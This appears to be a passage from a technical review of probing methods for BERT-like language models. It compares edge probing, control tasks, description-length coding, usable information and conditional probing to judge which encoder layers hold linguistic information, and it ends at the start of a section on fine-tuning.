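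Removing the memorizable items lowered the random encoder's accuracy by a larger percentage than the trained encoder's in 11 of the 17 datasets. In eight of these, its drop was more than twice as large. For part of speech, the trained encoder lost 15% of its accuracy and the random encoder lost 65%. The gap between the two, calculated from these percentages, was about 17 points on the full test set and 55 points on the remaining items.

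A random encoder supports memorization because it still gives each word piece its own vector, even if the values are arbitrary. *A Matter of Framing* reports a more direct check, using probes on an untrained multilingual BERT. For every task, the probes put nearly all their mixing weight on the first few layers. They identified the English input word with 92% accuracy, but its part of speech with only 40%.

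These results answer a common objection to edge probing. According to Ray Choudhury and Kalra, Voita and Titov had found no clear advantage for a trained encoder over a random one in four of seven datasets, which suggested that the probe was learning the task by itself. Memorizable items can hide a real difference because probes on both encoders get them right. With those items removed, the trained encoder scores far higher on most tasks. The method itself causes part of the random encoder's sharp drop, because the filter removes items that a probe can solve from the word alone, and a probe on a random encoder has little other information to use. The trained encoder's accuracy on the remaining items is more important evidence, since memorization cannot explain a score of 83 or 85.

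The trained encoder's advantage over the random one does not hold in every case. On the Winograd-style pronouns, a linear probe scored 48.4 with the trained BERT and 49.7 with the random one, both close to chance. On one dataset, a linear probe for whether any dependency links two words scored 64.5 with the trained encoder and 63.1 with the random one, but a probe with a hidden layer widened the gap to 86.7 against 80.1. Filtering did not call the result for relations into question, because so few items were memorizable that the scores hardly changed.

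None of this shows where in BERT the extra information is, because Ray Choudhury and Kalra used only the top layer. They argued that mixing the layers had made little difference in earlier work. Using one layer may be acceptable for comparing a trained encoder with a random one, but calculating an expected layer requires scores at several depths.

### What memorized items do to the expected layer

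Some arithmetic shows how memorized items would affect a layer profile. Suppose a probe answers a share $m$ of the test items correctly at every depth, starting with layer 0. Let $R_\ell$ be its accuracy on the other items when it can use the layers up to $\ell$. The overall score and its gain at each layer are

$$S_\ell = m + (1-m)\,R_\ell, \qquad \Delta_\ell = (1-m)(R_\ell - R_{\ell-1})$$

The factor $(1-m)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the expected layer, so it cancels. Perfectly memorized items raise the lexical baseline and reduce the total gain without changing the expected layer.

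In practice, a probe's accuracy on memorized items varies as layers are added, and this can shift the expected layer. Suppose a four-layer encoder's accuracy on the harder items, which need context, is 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60 at layers 0 to 4. The expected layer is 1.75. If 90% of the test set consists of memorized items that the probe always gets right, the overall scores are 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.96, and the expected layer is still 1.75. But if the probe gets only 99% of the memorized items right once layer 4 is added, the last score becomes 0.951 and the expected layer falls to 1.10. The scores on the harder items are the same, but the total gain is only about three points, so a loss of less than one point has a large effect.

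This matters most for part of speech and entities, which have many memorizable items and gain little from context. Filtering the test set and recalculating the cumulative scores would show whether their low expected layers depend on those small gains.

An experiment by Kunz and Kuhlmann comes close to this for part of speech. They tested each layer of BERT-base separately on words whose correct tag was not their most frequent one in the training data, so recalling the usual tag gives the wrong answer. Accuracy was very low in the first layers and much higher further up. Even when the probe had trained on all kinds of examples, it scored 11 to 35 points lower on these words than on the ordinary test set, depending on the layer. The layers above the lowest ones therefore contribute much more to tagging these words than the overall part-of-speech score suggests.

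Word identity can also hide information in the upper layers when researchers probe each layer by itself. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave the probe both layer 0 and the layer under study, and measured what the second added to the first. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Most of what faded was information that layer 0 already supplied, while the part that came from context stayed readable in much deeper layers. For entities, including layer 0 did not change the trend across layers. The cumulative probes of Tenney and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they always include layer 0.

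Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general remedy for scores that depend on the test data. A probe's score should be compared with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful number is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

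Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, a problem for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the test data changed, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the answer, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the drop does not indicate a failure of the model.

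The fractions used to calculate the expected layer have the same form, with the lexical baseline as the floor and the full probe's score in place of the ceiling. A true ceiling would be hard to find for linguistic labels, partly because annotators disagree.

Filtering out repeated spans removes only one kind of shortcut. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes predict a language learner's proficiency level from a text. Exams set different topics for different levels, so a probe can infer the level from the topic even when no test item repeats a training item. Testing on a collection of texts that was entirely absent from training lowers the scores of probes that rely on topic, and the paper's probes did not generalize to such texts.

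In tests of syntax, the meanings of words can provide a similar clue about which ones belong together. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* removed this clue by testing probes on grammatical sentences made with nonsense words. BERT's lead over a simple baseline shrank but was still 20.4 points by one measure. Information about which words usually go together therefore accounts for only part of the apparent syntax in BERT.

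### Labelling the same sentences in another way

Researchers can label the same spans in the same sentences using different sets of labels. The semantic roles in the 2019 study come from PropBank, which uses the same numbered roles for every verb. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and uses about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Beneficiary. FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, so a purchase has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

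*A Matter of Framing* compared the three schemes on the same English sentences, which contain 23,900 labelled verb-participant pairs. The probes used the 12-layer multilingual version of BERT. The table shows separate centers of gravity for the verb and the participant. The study did not train cumulative probes, so there are no expected layers to report.

| Scheme | English role labels | Verb, English | Participant, English | Verb, German | Participant, German |
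|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 5.47 | 6.11 | 5.18 | 6.12 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 4.28 | 6.05 | 5.24 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 4.36 | 6.16 | 5.13 | 5.75 |

The scheme made almost no difference for English participants, but for English verbs the center of gravity was more than a layer higher with PropBank than with the other two schemes. This is a large shift for this model, whose centers for all the English tasks, from identifying a word's position in the sentence to judging whether one sentence follows from another, ranged only from 3.13 to 6.28.

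The proposed explanation is that VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on which group a verb belongs to, so the probe needs to identify the verb. The mixing weights for these two schemes resembled those for recognizing a word or its dictionary form, while the weights for PropBank resembled those for dependencies. The number of labels is a less likely explanation, since VerbNet and FrameNet have very different numbers of roles but nearly the same center of gravity.

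The direction of the shift fits poorly with the simple picture that lower layers handle syntax and higher layers handle meaning. FrameNet is the most meaning-based of the three schemes and PropBank the closest to syntax, yet the FrameNet probe relied on lower layers for the verb than the PropBank probe did. A finding that semantic roles come after dependencies therefore depends partly on the use of PropBank to label the roles.

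The German results suggest that even naming the annotation scheme doesn't define a task precisely enough. In the German data, PropBank verbs had about the same center of gravity as verbs in the other schemes. The German PropBank labels were converted from an older collection annotated with FrameNet, and they stay consistent within each type of situation. *A Matter of Framing* suggests that this encouraged the probe to learn groups of verbs. This is plausible, but the German data has only about 5,500 pairs, and all these comparisons rely on mixing weights, which can shift for reasons unrelated to which layers hold the information.

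The results for proto-roles also depend on how the labels are handled. Tenney and colleagues predicted all the attributes at once with a single set of mixing weights, which were nearly equal across layers. *A Matter of Framing* gave each of 11 attributes its own probe and treated the annotators' ratings as numbers to predict. For the verb, the weights still showed no clear preference for any layers. For the participant, several attributes had weights concentrated in certain layers, like those for dependencies, and most of these attributes are typical of agents, such as being sentient or acting on purpose. The even spread found in 2019 may therefore come partly from averaging over attributes that behave differently. However, agents are usually subjects, so the probes may have been detecting grammar more than meaning.

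For syntax, the choice of annotation scheme changed the scores more than it changed which layers scored best. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two ways of drawing dependency trees in 13 languages. In "chased from the room", Universal Dependencies links "chased" directly to "room", while the surface-syntactic version links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room". They trained a probe on each layer of multilingual BERT to reconstruct the trees.

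On average, from layer 3 upwards, the probes reconstructed the Universal Dependencies trees better than the other scheme's trees, by at most three percentage points in any layer. The difference was probably not due to one scheme being harder to learn, because full parsers trained on the two did almost equally well (89.9% and 89.6% of links correct). Layers 7 and 8 generally gave the best results. Kulmizev and colleagues remark that this is higher than the position Tenney and colleagues found for syntax, but this compares a best single layer with an average over layers, and the two studies used different probes.

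## Experiments that change the probe

A probe is a trained network, so its score depends on what it can learn as well as on what the encoder supplies. If a large probe tags nearly every word with the correct part of speech from one layer's vectors, that layer may represent part of speech, or it may only distinguish words well enough for the probe to memorize a tag for each one. This matters for layer profiles because words may be easier to recognize at some layers than at others.

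### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can do by memorizing. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "met" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, and "soon" as a plural noun. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can do this control task only by recognizing each word and recalling its tag, and it has to guess for words that did not occur in training. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

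The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The 0.1-point gain could easily come from the larger probe's greater capacity to memorize. Researchers often try to limit memorization in large probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but this did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units helped, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. The edge probe also has a nonlinear network, with hidden layers much wider than 10 units, so memorization could also raise its scores.

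The case against larger probes was weaker for dependencies. The task was to find the word that each word depends on, and in the control version each vocabulary item always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of vectors with a single matrix, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative even though it found real dependencies 3.3 points more accurately. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax.

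Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Earlier studies had found the first layer slightly better than the second for part of speech. A linear probe confirmed that accuracy was higher on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but the probe was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer gives higher accuracy because words are easier to identify there, which helps a probe guess their tags.

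The second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Accuracy on the real task fell too. A layer can become more selective simply because words are harder to recognize from it, so higher selectivity doesn't mean that the second layer represents part of speech better. The result shows that a 0.6-point difference in accuracy is not a clean measure of grammatical information, but it leaves open which layer has more. For dependencies, using the bilinear probe, the first layer scored higher on both measures, with a selectivity of 6.7 against 6.2.

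Control accuracy can reflect the encoder as well as the probe. The control labels are random, but each is a fixed function of the word, and the encoder's vectors carry information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the usual classifier with a prompt, reports 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below the real task. By selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, the prompt was the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that random labels rule out any help from the encoder.

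Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probe accuracy. A useful control must match the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a vector transplanted from a model's step-by-step reasoning will have the intended effect. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore assigns a fixed random label to each position instead of each word. A second control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

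### The cost of transmitting the labels

A probe's accuracy after training does not measure how hard the task was to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes this difficulty. In their setup, a sender has the encoder's vectors and the correct labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.32 bits for 0.8.

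The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. In online coding, the sender doesn't have to transmit it, because both sides train identical probes on the labels sent so far. They start with a block of labels sent at full cost, train a probe on it, use that probe to encode the next block, and then train again on everything sent. With $K$ possible labels, $B$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

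$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of example $j$, $y_j$ is its label, and $p_{b-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $b-1$ blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels of four kinds, so encoding each one takes 2 bits without a probe. In the invented example below, a probe on layer A gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 after 100 training examples, while a probe on layer B is still at chance. After 400 examples, both probes give it a probability of 0.8.

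| Labels sent | Training examples so far | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 101 to 400 | 100 | 300 bits | 600 bits |
| 401 to 1,000 | 400 | 193 bits | 193 bits |
| Total | | 693 bits | 993 bits |

The final probes are equally good, but layer B costs 300 bits more because its probe needs more examples to find the pattern.

Voita and Titov also used a second code, whose length includes the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights. Training under this code removes units that the probe does not need. A probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training, it kept 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, but 272 and 260 for the control task, evidently because a probe needs to be bigger to memorize.

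The next table compares accuracy with the length of the online code, in thousands of bits, for real and control labels in ELMo.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to transmit. Accuracy gave this misleading result in eight of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, and code length in none. Code length also ranked layers 1 and 2 more consistently across random seeds. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the code for layer 1 was shorter than the code for layer 2 with all five seeds.

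Layer 1 therefore keeps its lead for part of speech when measured by code length, whereas its selectivity had made that lead doubtful. But this doesn't fully resolve Hewitt and Liang's objection, because the code will also be shorter if words are easier to recognize at layer 1 and recognizing them helps with tagging.

Voita and Titov then applied both codes to seven of the edge-probing tasks, comparing ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 are random. For semantic roles, the online code took 381,000 bits at layer 0. At layer 1, it took 365,000 bits with the random network and 212,000 with the trained one. The random network's improvement over layer 0 looks much smaller in code length than in accuracy, which was 81.1% at layer 0, 84.4% with the random network and 91.9% with the trained one.

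They report that layer 2 of the trained network was worse than layer 1 for every task. That holds for the code that transmits the weights, but the online code was slightly shorter at layer 2 for entities (26,000 bits against 27,000) and relations (8,600 against 8,800). Accuracy was also higher at layer 2 for both tasks. Two ways of estimating the same quantity can therefore rank layers differently when the layers' results are close.

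Ray Choudhury and Kalra counter that description-length probes are not strictly necessary, because ordinary linear and one-hidden-layer probes distinguish trained encoders from random ones once the test set excludes items that a probe could solve by memorization.

### Can a higher layer contain more information?

Control tasks and code lengths both assume that a probe which learns the task by itself is a problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this assumption. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

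$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label $T$, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector $R$ is known. Any real probe leaves at least that much uncertainty, so its result is a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view a researcher should always use the best one available, however large.

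The argument then turns on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Computing something from data cannot add information about anything else:

$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ alone, so the vectors cannot contain more information about the labels than $S$ does. If we assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, then the vectors also contain no less information than $S$, because a powerful enough program could reconstruct $S$ from them. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since it is almost impossible for two lists of hundreds of real numbers to match exactly.

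A word's vector at layer 0 lacks the context, so it can gain information at layer 1, where attention mixes in the other words. If that mixture is different for every sentence, the vector at layer 1 already identifies the whole sentence. A perfect probe could then do as well at layer 1 as at any higher layer, and every task that benefits from context would have an expected layer of exactly 1. Saying that layer 8 has "more information" about coreference than layer 3 can therefore only mean that the information is easier to extract at layer 8.

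Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity as a way of choosing probes. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring those that are bad at memorizing words. People who know a language have memorized many words, and it is not obvious why doing the same should count against a probe.

One study compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, in 11 languages. Each estimate came from the best of 50 trained probes. BERT gave more information than fastText about part of speech in only five languages. It gave more information about dependency labels in all 11, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty about the labels.

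The 12% figure for English makes BERT's contribution look smaller than it is. The labels have 4.48 bits of uncertainty, of which 1.00 bit remains with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. Context therefore removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with the word vectors.

Some results were impossible in theory. For example, the BERT probes did worse than the fastText probes on part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, although BERT's vectors should contain all the information in the word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little training data to extract it all. The results therefore depended on how easy the information was to extract, even though the study was designed to measure total information. The researchers recommend finding a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

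### Information a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their opening example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader without the key can use only the decrypted text.

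Their definition restricts the prediction methods to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss, in bits per label, that any member of the family can achieve given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $X$. If the family contains every possible function, their difference is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

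This makes comparing layers meaningful again. Hewitt and colleagues agree with the theorem but conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. Layer 8 can have more usable information than layer 3 if the layers in between have put it in a form that the chosen family of probes can read. Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, also describes probing as estimating the usable information that a network constructs.

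Any claim about a layer based on usable information depends on the chosen family of probes. A result for linear probes may not hold for other families, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct choice. Usable information also does not account for how many examples a probe needs, while code length does, so the two measures can rank layers differently.

The same study introduced conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to a baseline $B$, usually layer 0. One probe receives the baseline joined to the layer's vector $\phi(X)$, another receives the baseline joined to zeros, and the result is the difference between them:

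$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The usual method subtracts the baseline's score from the score of a probe on the layer alone, which can give a negative result for a useful layer. If a layer encoded only the tags of ambiguous words like "met", a probe on it would do worse than a probe on layer 0, because most words are unambiguous. Conditional probing would measure what the layer adds for the ambiguous words without lowering its score for the tags it lacks.

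Conditional probing also removes the advantage a layer gets from easily recognized words, so it can test Hewitt and Liang's explanation for ELMo. The table gives the results for linear probes, in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, usual | Layer 2, usual | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
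| Entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For part of speech, giving the probe the word halved layer 1's lead, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of that lead came from words being easier to recognize in layer 1. This comparison is stronger evidence than selectivity about which layer is better, because it measures what each layer adds to the same word information.

The same correction, which had changed the part-of-speech results for RoBERTa, also reduced the differences between the model's layers for dependency labels. A peak in the lower layers can therefore partly reflect where the probe can most easily identify the word itself.

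### Where accuracy peaks and where it grows

Conditional probing compares every layer with layer 0, so a layer gets credit for information that it merely passes on. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, replaced the baseline with the layer immediately below:

$$\mathrm{Acc}([l_i; l_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_{i-1})$$

They calculated this for seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, using a probe with 64 hidden units and averaging over ten random seeds. One comparison was between words whose correct tag is the most frequent one for that word and words whose correct tag is a less frequent one. They expected the words with less frequent tags to need more layers.

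Accuracy seemed to confirm this, peaking on average at layer 3.6 for usual tags and layer 6.1 for unusual ones. But the largest gain over the previous layer came earlier for unusual tags, at layer 1.3, than for usual ones, at layer 2.1. The first layers had added most of the readable information, which reached its maximum in the middle layers.

The second comparison was between finding the word that a given word depends on and finding the word one step further up the tree. Accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 for the nearer word and 6.7 for the further one, and the largest gains came at layers 2.1 and 2.0. Kunz and Kuhlmann also added up the gains over the first three layers, which made up 67% of the total for the nearer word and 61% for the further one. This suggests that the harder task depends a little more on higher layers.

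The choice of summary can change the order even within one model. In English BERT, layer 1 contributed 31% of the gain for usual tags and 46% for unusual ones, which makes the unusual tags look earlier. But the first three layers together contributed 83% for usual tags and 75% for unusual ones, which makes the unusual tags look later. None of these groupings gave the same order in all seven models.

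Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative gains to zero when they calculate the shares, so random rises in the upper layers aren't offset by random falls. This should make gains look more spread out than they are, so the dominance of the first layers is unlikely to be an artifact of that choice. Their measure compares each layer with the previous one, whereas the differential score of Tenney and colleagues uses cumulative probes, which can use every lower layer. If information becomes unreadable at layer 5 and readable again at layer 6, Kunz and Kuhlmann's measure shows a gain at layer 6, although a cumulative probe already had the information from the lower layers.

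### A center of mass for word meanings

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, January 2026) applied several of these ideas to much larger models. It examined 58 properties of English words, including how often a word occurs, how concrete its meaning is, and how pleasant people find it, in ten models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Most of the properties were averages of human ratings or reaction times, so the linear probes predicted numbers and were scored by $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

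As a control, they shuffled the values among the words and trained the probes again. Selectivity was the real $R^2$ minus the shuffled one. They then calculated a center of mass for each property:

$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\ell/L)\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the selectivity at layer $\ell$ minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. Dividing by $L$ puts models of different depths on one scale, on which the top layer is 1.

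The formula looks like that of the expected layer, but here $\Delta_\ell$ is a height rather than a gain. Take a four-layer model with selectivities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. All of the improvement comes at layer 2, halfway up, but the center of mass is (0.50 + 0.75 + 1.00)/3 = 0.75 because the property stays readable at layers 3 and 4. The center of mass therefore describes where a property is readable, which can be well above the layer where it became readable.

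Word frequency and similar properties had low centers of mass, while concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning had higher ones. The order was fairly consistent across models when each word's vector was averaged over 50 sentences containing it. Every pair of models had a rank correlation above 0.30, and some pairs of similar design exceeded 0.70. These results support the general idea that properties closely tied to a word's form become readable before properties of its meaning. They don't test the order of parsing, semantic roles and coreference, since all 58 properties belong to single words.

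The profiles were also quite flat. With vectors taken from sentences, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network. Words presented on their own gave sharper, later peaks. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that how the vectors were extracted mattered about as much as which model was used.

Their selectivity measures something different from Hewitt and Liang's, which used the same words in training and testing, so a probe could memorize their random tags. Here each word has one value and appears in either the training set or the test set, so memorizing the shuffled values doesn't help on the test set. The shuffled $R^2$ was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, because the probes had fitted noise. Subtracting it raises the score most at the layers where shuffled labels cause the worst overfitting. A layer with a real $R^2$ of 0.30 and a shuffled one of −0.20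 would score 0.50, ahead of a layer with 0.40 and −0.05, which would score 0.45.

The choice of measure affects where the best layers are. For the bidirectional models, 7% of the best layers by selectivity were in the top fifth of the network, compared with 30% by plain $R^2$. For the left-to-right models, the figure was below 1% on both measures, so the finding that the uppermost layers are poor places to probe is much firmer for those models.

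### When probes disagree about a layer

Suppose layer 3 of an encoder stores two values, one for the subject and one for the verb, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The probe has to predict whether subject and verb agree. The answer depends on the product of the two values, so no linear probe can get all four combinations right, but a probe with a hidden layer can. If layer 6 stores the product separately, a linear probe will succeed there. Switching from the linear probe to the one with a hidden layer therefore changes the layer at which agreement is located from 6 to 3.

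When a linear probe succeeds only at a higher layer than a nonlinear one, each result is correct for what that kind of probe can extract. A reasonable inference is that the lower layer already contains the necessary information and that the encoder has put it in a simpler form by the higher layer. If the nonlinear probe also does well on a control task, though, its success at the lower layer may owe much to memorization. Code lengths at the two layers would help to show how much the probe itself contributes.

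A cumulative probe's score does not rise when a later layer puts information in a simpler form if the probe could already do the combining itself. The edge probe is nonlinear, so in this example its score would rise at layer 3 and might not change at layer 6. Expected layers calculated from its scores can therefore be lower than the layer at which the encoder finishes combining the information.

Single-layer probes can also peak at a much higher layer than the one where cumulative scores level off. If single-layer accuracy peaks at layer 7 but the cumulative score stops rising at layer 3, layers 4 to 7 have probably gathered or rearranged information that the lower layers together already supplied. If single-layer accuracy then falls while the cumulative score stays flat, the information has become harder to read from the higher layers. Conditional probing can show whether the lost information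 is mostly about the word itself.

A claim that one task comes before another is strongest when the order holds for linear and nonlinear probes, and for both peaks and gains. If the order changes, as it did for usual and unusual tags, the claim has to include the probe and measure used. A linear probe can read unusual tags best at layer 7 even if most of the information it needs became available at layer 1.

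## Experiments that change the model or the language

Most of the evidence so far comes from ELMo and English versions of BERT. The order of tasks should recur in models with other designs and in other languages if it reflects something general about predicting words, but it may not if it depends on details of BERT's training.

Studies of other models use different kinds of probes, so their numbers are not interchangeable, and comparisons within a single study are safer. Even for BERT-large alone, two measures of where coreference is located differed by six layers, with the expected layer below the center of gravity.

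### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries and colleagues (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the order holds for Dutch. They compared BERTje, a BERT model trained only on Dutch, with multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both models have 12 layers. The researchers used six datasets to cover four tasks: part of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference. They used single-layer probes and probes that mix all the layers, so their results are more comparable to the 2019 centers of gravity than to the expected layers.

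Both models showed roughly the same progression as the original BERT. This is modest evidence, because four tasks can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The two models also aren't independent tests, because the probes used the same Dutch sentences.

On every task, the most informative layers were lower in multilingual BERT than in the Dutch model, so de Vries and colleagues attribute the shift to a general difference between the models. Such a shift can move every task by a layer or more without changing their order, so "dependencies are at layer 7" could be true of one BERT model and false of another with the same number of layers.

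It isn't clear why the multilingual model's best layers are lower. Choosing among word pieces from 104 languages may take up more of its upper layers, leaving less room there for other information. That would fit the direction of the shift, but testing it would require models that differ only in the number of training languages. The multilingual model also usually splits Dutch words into more pieces than a Dutch model does, because its vocabulary has to cover many languages. If the lower layers first had to reassemble the words, however, the best layers would be higher.

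For part of speech, de Vries and colleagues also looked beyond the overall score and found that information about the task was spread across the network, with different layers specializing in different things. They therefore recommend combining layers instead of choosing the one with the best overall score. Aoyama and Schneider's later results for English, which differed widely between kinds of words, are consistent with this.

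Dutch is closely related to English, so it is a fairly easy test. Turkish would be harder because, unlike English, it marks the object of a verb with an ending on the noun. "Köpek adamı ısırdı" means "the dog bit the man", and the final "ı" of "adamı" shows that the man is the one bitten, even if "adamı" comes first. A probe given only layer 0 can learn what this ending usually means. The lexical baseline for semantic roles should therefore be higher in Turkish and the gain from context smaller. That could change the expected layer even if the two models worked in the same way.

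Fine distinctions probably don't carry over well between languages, since the order of easy and hard examples was not the same across all seven of Kunz and Kuhlmann's language-specific BERT models. The Dutch result supports a rough progression, but it does not show that neighbouring tasks stay in the same order across languages.

### Bidirectional models with other training tasks

BERT learns by filling in blanks. ELECTRA, a model with a similar design, learns by deciding whether each word in a text is the original, after a small second network has filled some positions with plausible words. XLNet predicts words in many orders, so it learns to use context from both sides without the blank markers that BERT needs.

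Fayyaz and colleagues compared ELECTRA and XLNet with BERT. They trained a separate probe on each layer and measured how compactly the labels could be encoded. This method avoids the problem that XLNet's short layer 0 vectors cause for mixing weights. Linguistic information tended to be in later layers in ELECTRA than in BERT, and in earlier layers in XLNet.

The training tasks could plausibly explain this. To classify "pushed" in "Mary pushed John" as original or replaced, ELECTRA has to measure how well a visible word fits its sentence, and information about grammar and meaning is useful for that up to the final layer. A model that has to predict a word can lose some of this information in its top layers as it narrows down the candidates. But ELECTRA and XLNet also differ from BERT in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training task.

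In these results, the location of the information varies between models. The middle layers of ELECTRA and XLNet are not equivalent, which rules out a simple rule such as "syntax is in the middle layers". The tasks could still come in the same order within each model.

A method that needs no labelled training data gives some support to that weaker claim. *How is BERT surprised?* uses anomalous sentences and fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. If $\mu_\ell$ is the mean vector at layer $\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ describes how the vectors vary around it, the surprisal of a token with vector $h$ is

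$$-\log p_\ell(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_\ell)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(h-\mu_\ell) + \text{constant}$$

Surprisal is high when a vector is far from the usual vectors at that layer. A researcher can compare a normal sentence with one that contains an error and look for the layer where their surprisal begins to differ. The error might break a rule of grammar, as in "the cat have slept", or leave the sentence grammatical but senseless, as in "the cat read the soup".

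RoBERTa, which did best of the three models, showed surprisal at grammatical anomalies in earlier layers than at anomalies of meaning. Violations of common sense produced no surprisal at any intermediate layer. No probe was trained to recognize nouns or agents, so this order cannot come from a probe learning the task by itself. However, the method detects only that a vector is unusual, which can have other causes. In the lower layers, surprisal correlated strongly with word rarity, though less so in higher layers. The result also compares only two broad kinds of error, so it cannot show whether entities come before semantic roles.

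### Probing after fine-tuning

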